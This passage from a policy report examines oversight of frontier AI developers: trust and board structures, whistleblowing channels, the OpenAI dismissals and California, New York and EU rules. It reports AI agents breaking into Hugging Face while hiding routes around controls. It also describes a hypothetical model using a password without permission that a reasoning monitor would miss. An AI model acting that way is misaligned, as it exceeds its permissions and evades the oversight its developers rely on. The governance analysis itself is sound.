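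Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust works differently, because it acts mostly through the directors it elects. It has five trustees, who choose their own successors. The trust holds a special share, called Class T, that carries no financial rights but lets the trustees elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains how that number rose in stages. It is now a majority of the authorised seats.

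The trustees can't stop a launch or dismiss the chief executive. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to the company's share prospectus, they have no authority over daily management or strategy. If the trustees objected to Heron, they would have to persuade the directors they had elected. If that failed, they could replace those directors with people who would vote to overrule or dismiss the chief executive. This could work against a company that drifts from its purpose over several years, but it is far too slow for a launch three weeks away.

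The launch decision might not even reach the directors. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement in the prospectus for management to defer to the board on releasing a dangerous model.

Anthropic's safety policy gives the trustees one direct say, which is that a Risk Report needs their approval if a marginal-risk argument plays a major role in it. The two executives who sign the report are well placed to decide what counts as "major", and they could avoid needing that approval by presenting the marginal-risk argument as the second of three reasons. A better rule would send every draft to the trustees and let them decide whether it needs their approval.

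The trustees can get information by requesting outside reviews of Risk Reports, a right they gained in April. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous reading of the company's charter, the company must also notify them before it takes certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model.

### A majority that lasted about a month

On 14 April 2026 Anthropic announced that the trustees had appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, to the board, and that directors appointed by the Trust now made up a majority. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston, who had been tracking whether the company would keep its promise of a majority, said it "kinda" had.

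Another of the Trust's directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and loops found the seat still empty on 7 October. That left six directors, three of them elected by the Trust. The charter then in force let the chief executive break ties, so for more than four months Dario Amodei, whom the Trust's majority was supposed to check, had the deciding vote if the board split evenly.

Nothing suggests that anyone planned this, and there may have been no close votes. The trustees could have ended it by filling the seat. But it shows that one empty seat can suspend a majority of one.

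### What changed when Anthropic listed its shares

Anthropic restructured its voting rights to prepare for selling shares to the public. It sold the shares at $83 each, and trading began on 19 November (Anthropic, 2026). The table is based on Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus it filed on 26 October.

| Share class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Financial rights |
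|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | General matters, one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of directors | No |
| F | The seven co-founders, through a jointly owned company | General matters and the other directors, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
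| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

According to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), the founders' share was added after the first draft of the prospectus and has no expiry date. Issuing more Class A stock won't dilute it. If the founders can't agree, its votes generally follow those of the other shareholders.

The founders also gained influence over the Trust's board majority. The trustees choose three of the seven directors on their own, and the founders control the general vote that fills another three. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trustees also nominate the seventh director, but can't install or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*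 reports that Daniela Amodei, the company's president and a co-founder, sits on that committee.

If the board splits three to three over a dangerous model, the seventh director decides, and the trustees can't replace that director unless the founders' side agrees. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, called the Trust's authority "watered down" in The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026). The founders can't choose the seventh director alone either, so each side can veto the other's candidate. But a stalemate leaves the seat empty, and the Trust has already lost its majority once because of an empty seat.

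### What stockholders can change

Anthropic has always let stockholders override the Trust in some circumstances. Under "failsafe" provisions in its 2023 design, a large enough supermajority could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The company described the Trust as experimental and wanted a way out if it worked badly. Fortune (2026) called the investors' power a kill switch.

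The size of the supermajority matters a great deal, but outsiders couldn't look it up before the listing. Loops found no override in the charter, and converting the Trust's share into ordinary stock required the trustees' consent, so the override had to be in the unpublished trust agreement.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If that is right, the Trust's survival depends on them and very little on investors who bought shares in November. Employees who joined Anthropic because of its safety mission might protect the trustees. But they also own stock, and they would probably side with a popular chief executive against five trustees most of them have never met.

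The Trust gains power if the founders leave, and Mowshowitz expects it to run the company once enough of them have gone. But he describes it as a body for good governance rather than for AI safety, and the appointments largely support that description. When Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar became a trustee, the Trust's chair praised his background in "law, governance, and international affairs". The directors the trustees have elected include Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix, and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft. KSL reports that Liddell and Narasimhan sit on the board's safety and risk committee. Both are experienced at running large organisations, but they would need expert staff to find weak claims in a safety case.

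### How a listing changes the pressure on overseers

A stock listing usually makes it harder for managers to give up revenue. At Anthropic, the founders' votes remove the most direct threat, because outside shareholders can't vote out a board for being too cautious, though this also means they can't vote out a reckless one. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that the company also warned investors that its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. Because of that warning, investors can't easily claim later that they weren't told.

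The share price is a subtler source of pressure. When a private company delays a model, the cost appears in its accounts months later, if anyone notices. At a listed company, the share price can fall the same afternoon, and every employee with shares can calculate how much they lost. Directors and trustees may own no shares themselves, but they will hear from people who do.

In exchange, outsiders get better information. Much of what is publicly known about the Trust's present powers comes from a document Anthropic had to file to sell shares.

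OpenAI has postponed its stock market listing until 2027, citing growing doubts about the safety of AI models among its reasons, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Anthropic überflügelt bei Börsengang SpaceX-Erlös* (2026). Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the foundation's power over directors and the committee's contractual rights would survive a listing. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the foundation keeps control as long as it holds a special class of stock. The foundation's board, most of whose members also sit on the company's board, decides whether to give that stock up. The foundation's board would have to give the attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change that removed the foundation's right to appoint directors. Someone Fortune interviewed in June would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to modify the agreement because the company's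 structure was hurting its share price.

Alphabet, which has been listed for two decades, has announced nothing like OpenAI's committee or Anthropic's Trust. Some of its directors sit on the AGI Futures Council, but the council only advises. A director who wanted to stop a Gemini release would need to persuade the whole board. Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, could replace that board because they control a majority of Alphabet's votes through shares that carry ten votes each.

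### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI's history shows why an overseer shouldn't be judged by its legal powers alone. On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The four directors who made the decision were Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. They had full legal authority, because the nonprofit controlled the business and no investor had a vote that could reverse their decision. Four days later Altman had a deal to return, and only D'Angelo of the four directors kept his seat.

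The directors complained largely about a lack of reliable information. Toner gave the fullest account in May 2024 on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. She said the board learned from Twitter that the company had launched ChatGPT. She also said that Altman had not told the directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that on several occasions he had given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Microsoft's early launch of GPT-4 in India fits this pattern.

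A law firm's review for OpenAI's next board found that a breakdown in trust had caused the chief executive's dismissal, rather than concern about the safety of the company's products or the pace of its work. OpenAI's new leadership took that as vindication. But the finding doesn't rule out a link to safety, because directors can't oversee safety if they can't rely on what the chief executive tells them about safety processes, even when no particular product alarms them.

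OpenAI's directors lost mainly because the company's value lay in its staff, who could leave. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many also stood to gain from a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. Investors wanted Altman back for similar reasons.

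The directors made their position worse by giving the public, and most of the staff, almost no explanation beyond one phrase about candour. Mira Murati, whom they named interim chief, soon backed Altman's return, and so did Sutskever, who had voted to remove him. By then the remaining directors could only threaten to let the company collapse. In their letter, the staff accused the directors of saying that this "would be consistent with the mission". Perhaps it would have been, but the staff would have continued the same work at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority.

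The episode suggests that small powers are more useful than large ones. Dismissing a chief executive forces every employee to pick a side, while asking to delay one model by two weeks doesn't. Kolter's report of no pushback is at least consistent with that. By this standard, OpenAI's committee is better equipped than its 2023 board was, while Anthropic's trustees mostly hold the larger, less useful kind of power. If the directors they elected dismissed Amodei, he would keep a share in the founders' 50.1% of the votes, which fill three board seats, and he could hold one of those seats himself.

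A board committee or trust that may have to use a major power, such as removing the chief executive, needs to prepare in advance. It needs its own lawyers, written evidence it can show to staff, and a successor who has agreed to stay. It also helps if the chief executive's allies can't offer all the staff new jobs within days, though no governance document can ensure that.

### Evidence from banks

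Some of the best evidence on whether strong internal overseers reduce risk comes from banking. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) scored about 70 large, listed US bank groups each year from 1995 to 2010 on the strength and independence of their risk management. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive, was among its five best-paid people, and earned a large fraction of the chief executive's pay. It also scored higher if the board's risk committee met often and included an independent director with banking experience.

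The study's main measure of danger was tail risk, the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days, or about 13 days a year. Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had lower tail risk during it, along with fewer bad loans and better returns. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year tended to be followed by lower tail risk in the next.

This evidence from banks is better than any available for AI companies, and it supports choosing overseers with status, expertise and time. It supports paying a chief risk officer like a top executive more directly than it supports creating a committee, because the score combines the two and several of its components concern the officer. Cautious banks may also be more likely to appoint powerful risk officers, in which case their caution partly explains the result. Following the same banks over time reduces this problem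 but doesn't eliminate it.

Part of the finding won't transfer to AI. A bank has a loss record for every trading day, so its risk officer can be proved right within a few years, but there is no such record for the catastrophes that AI safety frameworks describe. Share prices reflect only the harm that reaches shareholders. Bank examiners also inspect a bank's controls, which gives its risk officer outside support that the head of safety at an AI company mostly lacks.

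### The Delaware cases

Delaware law applies directly to OpenAI's company and to Anthropic because both are Delaware corporations. Since the 1990s, Delaware courts have held that directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's main legal and safety risks. Shareholders who sue on the company's behalf over a failure to do so almost always lose, but two cases they didn't lose show what a court considers no effort.

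In 2015, ice cream made by Blue Bell Creameries caused an outbreak of listeria, a dangerous bacterium, and three people died. Shareholders alleged in a lawsuit that managers had received positive listeria tests for years, while the board's minutes contained no sign that directors had heard of them. The board had no food-safety committee and didn't require managers to report on the subject. Blue Bell answered that it complied with food regulations and that inspectors visited its plants. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court found this insufficient because managers' compliance with regulations didn't show that the directors had tried to oversee food safety, which was critical to a company that sold only ice cream.

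Boeing's case concerned two crashes of the 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. In 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery let shareholders pursue claims against the company's directors. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that managers raised the subject only when they chose to. The court also accepted for the moment that the directors had treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. Both rulings assumed the allegations were true and decided only that the claims could go ahead. Blue Bell's case then settled for $60 million and Boeing's for $237.5 million.

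A frontier AI developer would struggle to argue that its models' behaviour is less central to its business than preventing listeria is to an ice-cream maker's. Both companies have a board-level committee with safety in its remit, which Blue Bell and Boeing lacked. That probably protects their directors from the claim that they set up no oversight at all. Directors could still face the claim that they knew of warnings and ignored them, and the Hugging Face breach is uncomfortable on that point. If the June alert stopped with the on-call staff, the directors didn't knowingly ignore it, but a reporting system that lets such an alert stop there looks a good deal like Blue Bell's.

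The threat of a lawsuit is still a weak protection for the public. Directors who try to oversee a risk but do it badly are generally not held liable. Any money goes to the company rather than to the people it harmed, and a ruling comes years after the event, too late to help with a catastrophe. Anthropic's listing does widen the group of shareholders who can sue, because this kind of claim requires no minimum stake, unlike a claim over the company's public purpose.

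Blue Bell's shareholders built their case by obtaining the board's minutes and pointing to what was missing. A director at an AI company can check for similar gaps by reading the last year of minutes for any mention of a model that evaded its restrictions, who reported it and how soon.

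## How staff can object to a leadership decision

Board minutes contain only what somebody chose to report, and most of the people who could report a problem with a chief executive's decision work for the chief executive. In Heron's case, the chief executive turned down the restricted release and decided to ship to everyone with extra monitoring. Suppose a tester knows that the monitoring reads the model's written reasoning, and that Heron didn't mention the password there in the six cases where it used one without permission. The monitoring could therefore miss this behavior, and knowing that would probably change the decision. But the advisory group has finished its work, and the tester's manager has already lost the argument once.

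A tester who objects to a launch shouldn't be able to stop it alone. If each of 50 testers had a veto, and each independently objected to one safe release in ten, only about one safe release in 200 would go out. Instead, someone who can reopen the decision should read the objection before launch day and reply to it.

People usually raise concerns inside the company first. *Call on AI Companies*, a campaign post that asks AI developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays rewards for tips about financial wrongdoing. Three-quarters of the people who received a reward had first tried to raise the problem internally. The figure can't show how often internal complaints succeed, because it leaves out everyone whose employer listened and who therefore had no reason to go to the SEC.

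### Six routes

The table runs from the route closest to the decision to the one furthest away.

| Route | Who receives the objection | What protects the sender | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissent attached to the written case | The people deciding, with the case itself | The company asked for criticism | The drafters soften it, or leaders decide before a draft exists |
| A named officer | One senior person, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | The company's ban on retaliation | The officer approved the decision in question |
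| An anonymous report | Compliance or legal staff, or a hotline | The recipient doesn't know who sent it | So few people knew the facts that managers can guess |
| A direct line to the board | A director or a board committee | The ban on retaliation, and a recipient whom the chief executive doesn't manage | Part-time directors hand it back to management to investigate |
| A regulator | A state or federal official | The law | The official lacks the expertise or power to act in time |
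| The public | Journalists, or anyone who reads a post | Very little | The sender loses the job and still can't publish the evidence |

As staff take an objection further outward, the recipient is more independent but gets less information, and gets it later. Heron's tester can attach all six logs to a dissent, but couldn't give them to a reporter without breaking a confidentiality agreement.

Anonymous reporting gives the least protection to the staff who know the most. If eight people read the Heron logs, an anonymous report about the password has eight possible authors, and a manager who remembers who argued in the last meeting can narrow that down quickly. If hundreds of staff also received a document that mentions the password, any of them could have written the report, which is a good reason to circulate such documents widely.

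### Anthropic's rules

Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its scaling policy anonymously or under their own names. They can choose among recipients who include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a director. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, record its findings and protect the reporter from retaliation.

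The board receives a quarterly update on all these reports, including those the company could not substantiate. If directors saw only the substantiated reports, they would depend on management's opinion of which complaints had merit, and would not see patterns such as five rejected complaints about the same team.

The rules are weakest for complaints about the chief executive. The policy guarantees that staff can take a complaint to a director only when it is about the officer. Someone who thinks the chief executive broke the policy can go to the officer or another executive, both of whom probably work for the chief executive. Anthropic could close this gap by extending the guarantee to complaints about the chief executive.

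The quarterly updates would also be too slow for a case like Heron's, with three weeks until launch. The faster notice to the board wouldn't help much, because it has to wait until the company has substantiated the report.

This channel is for breaches of the policy. An employee who thinks a Risk Report followed every rule but reached the wrong conclusion has to object while colleagues are commenting on the draft. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust also receive these comments, including criticism the executives rejected, but normally only after the approval.

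Anthropic shares the final, unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees, and a version with minimal redactions with all staff who have ordinary clearance. People outside the drafting team can then spot mistakes, compare the full report with the public one, and complain if the public version leaves out something important. If the officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust agrees with a complaint, and the report covers a model past the threshold for automating research, Anthropic must commission an outside review.

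Anthropic has also limited its use of non-disparagement clauses, contract terms that forbid criticising the company, often as a condition of severance pay. It says it won't impose them in a way that could discourage people from raising safety concerns in public, and that any clause it offers will let the person reveal that the clause exists. Otherwise, outsiders might mistake a former employee's silence for contentment. The duty to keep information confidential still applies, and an employer can dismiss an outspoken employee for breaching it.

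### OpenAI's policy and Google's

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy after a scandal over clauses in its staff agreements, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (2025), a group that supports insiders at AI companies. In May 2024, Vox reported that departing staff who refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement risked losing shares they had already earned. That July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's agreements could penalise staff for taking concerns to federal regulators and made them give up their right to a whistleblower's reward, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*.

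In April 2024 OpenAI opened the Integrity Line, a hotline that takes anonymous reports at any hour. The company's current policy on raising concerns bans retaliation and confirms that employees may go to government agencies, including the SEC and California's attorney general. It handles AI safety concerns through a separate process from misconduct, which matters because a tester who thinks a launch is unwise isn't accusing anybody of wrongdoing. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the policy the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company.

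Google is harder to judge. It has the usual large-company code of conduct that bans retaliation, but in July 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative listed Google DeepMind among the developers that had not published a whistleblowing policy. Anthropic was on the same list, and said in the survey behind Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) that its policy was not public, although its scaling policy already contained several of the promises above. Outsiders can therefore compare what OpenAI and Anthropic promise, but they can't tell from a published policy whether a Google DeepMind researcher who objects to a Gemini launch has any way to reach a director of Alphabet.

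### What SB 53 protects

In September 2025 the California Legislature turned some of these promises into law with SB 53. Its strongest whistleblower protections are for "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not stop them from reporting certain dangers, or punish them for it, if they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem.

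The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public through a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

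Heron's tester would struggle to show that six unauthorised uses of a password, though worrying, could lead to 50 casualties. The tester would have a stronger case if the company had skipped a review that its published framework required, because a large developer that breaks its own framework breaks SB 53. Any employee, covered or not, can report a breach of the law to the authorities under California's older whistleblower rules. A vague framework therefore gives staff less protection, because it contains fewer definite promises that they could report the company for breaking.

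Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. Every month, the company must tell the person who made a report how the investigation is going and what action the company has taken. It must share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out any officer or director the report accuses.

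If an employee sues and shows that protected reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. A judge deciding whether to block the dismissal while the case is pending must consider its chilling effect on other staff.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds several gaps in the law. It is unclear exactly who is covered, though the institute thinks most safety staff probably are. The law excludes outside evaluators and contractors, who often do safety testing. The law doesn't explicitly protect anyone who goes public, even in an emergency. Companies may try to work out who sent an anonymous report. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches, so the threat of a lawsuit matters more than the fine. If the attorney general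 learns of a real danger that breaks no law, the office has no clear mandate to step in.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been the company's technical contact for METR during the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. All three had openly criticised the direction of AI development.

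Balesni and Korbak had also raised their concerns internally. Balesni wanted AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation republished by Hindustan Times, reports that he shared a proposal with colleagues and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. Korbak had complained internally that METR would get too little access.

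On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra used a technique that made the model more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Balesni says the company suspected Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood Research scientist who had worked on METR's report. Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later the company dismissed the three in simultaneous meetings.

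OpenAI says a thorough investigation found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". Its statement, printed in full in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), describes "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three had discussed in public. The company says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and is forgiving of mistakes made in good faith. It told the Journal that Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the firings.

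The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and say OpenAI never explained in writing what they had mishandled. Korbak says OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which it was his job to do. Balesni says the company had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he removed the company's secrets from his proposal before sharing it. Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. She had needed the access for recruiting and had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI told the Journal it had no problem with the access itself.

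On 8 October the three dismissed researchers published a four-page letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside safety assessors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to let its researchers keep talking to researchers elsewhere. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes their request for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations. According to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), they also wrote that the dismissals had left colleagues "afraid to speak". OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

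### What remains in dispute

OpenAI hasn't said what information it says the three mishandled or who received it. Its statements about METR are hard to reconcile. It told Fortune there was a pattern of misconduct and did not link the dismissals to the researchers' dealings with METR. But KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the mishandling "went beyond" their work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that some of the mishandling involved that work. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

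Outsiders also cannot tell whether the researchers' advocacy played any part. Mowshowitz writes that most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believed the researchers, largely because of the company's record. In 2024 OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak, but he says it was really because he had taken security concerns to the board. Mowshowitz also grants that an employer can have good legal and ethical reasons not to publish its evidence against former staff.

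SB 53 might help the three less than expected. Neither METR nor Redwood Research is on the law's list of protected recipients, so the law doesn't clearly protect what employees tell outside evaluators as part of their job. Balesni's conversation with a senior executive might qualify for protection if he had reasonable cause to think the new model designs posed a catastrophic risk. If a court found that the conversation had contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove its reasons for dismissing him.

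Even if OpenAI was right on every point, its staff saw three prominent critics leave on the same day without a published explanation, and many will have concluded that they could lose their jobs for criticizing the company. A company can reduce this damage by giving dismissed staff written reasons. It can also have a board committee examine the evidence before the company dismisses anyone who has recently raised a safety objection. The committee could then tell staff whether it agreed with the dismissal, without disclosing the details.

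### Objections that went outside

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to slow automated AI development. Wang later put the number at nearly 1,400 and guessed that this was 8–10% of the staff of the leading laboratories. The letter is only weak evidence that internal channels failed, because one chief executive can't grant an industry-wide slowdown.

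In November, more than two dozen sources told Axios that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would choose profit over safety or had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

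The word "many" doesn't give a number, and people who talk to reporters are rarely a cross-section of staff. Staff may also still disagree after a good process, since leaders can listen carefully to an objection and reject it. But employees who had received a serious answer would be less likely to describe their executives as out of touch. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic replied that it might hold back "even when it costs us". In the replies Mills quotes, neither company denied that staff had these doubts.

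Going public has sometimes been followed by results. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a widely read warning, days after the outside report on the Hugging Face breach. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman both endorsed slowing down in September. The breach probably influenced them more than any resignation did, but an employee deciding between a hotline and a viral post will have noticed that the endorsements came after the resignation.

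After the Axios report, Representative Greg Casar of Texas said Americans deserved to hear directly from these employees, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*. The Institute for Law & AI warns that members of Congress may not count as a "federal authority" under SB 53, so employees should see a lawyer before speaking to them.

### Signs that a channel works

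When The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had ignored staff warnings about safety, the company pointed out that it had internal channels for reporting problems, according to the Israeli ynet report *אחרי פרשות סוכני ה-AI*. Having such channels doesn't show that they work. The AI Whistleblower Initiative wants companies to publish both their policies and evidence of how well those policies work.

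- The number of reports, by route and by subject. Zero is a bad sign at a company with thousands of staff and a record of incidents. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their company's policy, so the company should also ask in an anonymous survey whether people know where to send a report and would dare to. From January 2027 California's attorney general must publish yearly figures on the reports that covered employees make to the state. They will be anonymous totals, which may not reveal much about any one company.
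- The time to a first answer from somebody with the power to act, and how many answers came before the decision took effect. SB 53's monthly updates are a minimum. With three weeks until launch, an objection to Heron needs an answer within days.
- Decisions that changed. The company should record each objection beside the decision it concerned, with what leaders did and why. If a hundred objections over two years changed nothing, either the staff are poor judges or nobody is weighing what they write, and a director should read a sample to find out which.
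- What happened to the people who objected. Suppose 20 employees raise concerns under their own names and six leave within a year, at a company where one employee in ten normally leaves. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time. Some may have left in frustration rather than under pressure, so someone outside their management should interview them. The board should also see their pay and promotions compared with those of similar colleagues.

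## What laws and public agreements require

Staff and directors mostly rely on rules that the company wrote for itself and can rewrite. A few laws and agreements now limit that freedom. California and the EU have laws in force, New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026. Neither the laws nor the accord specify who must approve a release. The two state laws mainly require a company to publish how it manages risk and to follow what it publishes.

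| Instrument | What it asks of internal decision-making | Enforcer and penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Publish a safety framework and comply with it, describe internal governance, and send the state summaries of risk from internal use | Attorney general; up to $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York, as amended | Publish a framework and adhere to it, file disclosures, and report safety incidents | Department of Financial Services; up to $1 million per violation | 1 January 2027 |
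| Safety and security chapter of the EU code of practice | Assign responsibility for risk across the board, executives and operating teams | European Commission, under the AI Act; up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| White House Accord | Set up internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee | Nobody; no penalty | Signed 29 September 2026; first deadline 31 December 2026 |

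### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) places its main duties on "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, several of which concern leadership. The company must explain how it reviews risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it "extensively internally". It must also explain which governance practices ensure that staff follow the framework, and how it manages the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight.

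SB 53 requires a company to describe its review process, but it sets no capability threshold and doesn't require a board committee or a second person's approval. A company could arguably comply by having its head of product read the test results and decide alone, provided it published that rule and followed it. The company also judges when internal use has become extensive, so a model that spreads gradually from team to team can go unreviewed under SB 53 as easily as under a company's own policy.

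By the time it releases a new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. These summaries are exempt from public records requests. State officials could therefore learn that a company's testers are worried about its strongest unreleased model, while customers and investors would not.

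SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A chief executive who praises a model's safeguards at a launch therefore needs to know what the Safeguards Report contains.

The maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which is small next to the $500 million that a month's delay cost in the earlier invented example. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and that office has to find out about the violation first. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group also quotes Governor Gavin Newsom as saying that the bill "does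 a little, not enough".

SB 53 also gives a company 30 days after making a material change to its framework to publish the change and a justification. The text seems to let a company loosen a rule, release a model the next day and explain the change weeks later, though a court might hold it to the published version until then. The law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between the developer and a federal agency, which is another reason for a safety officer to read major contracts before anyone signs them.

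### Why the Hugging Face lawsuit rests on other laws

SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Three of its four categories require death, bodily injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to draw out that behaviour and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

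OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so only the fourth category could apply. OpenAI could argue that the agents were hacking rather than deceiving anyone, and the state could answer that the agents concealed routes around the company's controls. It isn't obvious who would win.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November without relying on that argument. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws in its caption. These older laws may be more useful than SB 53 because they let a court order a company to change how it tests its models, whereas SB 53 provides only a fine when a company breaks its framework. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.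 An OpenAI spokesperson told reporters that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI has engaged constructively with the attorney general, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act began as a more demanding bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 brought it close to SB 53. Large developers must implement, publish and follow frameworks (Davis Polk, 2026). The law covers models that are developed, deployed or operating even partly in New York, so a company can't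 avoid it by keeping its offices in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

The main difference from California is that a new office in the Department of Financial Services will have the power to write rules. It could use them to fill gaps in the law, whereas California's attorney general can only sue. The department already holds executives personally accountable. Its cybersecurity regulation requires a bank's or insurer's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer to sign an annual statement on whether the firm complied. A similar rule for AI developers would require two executives to sign a statement on whether the company had followed its framework, though the office may choose something milder.

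### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements by other means.

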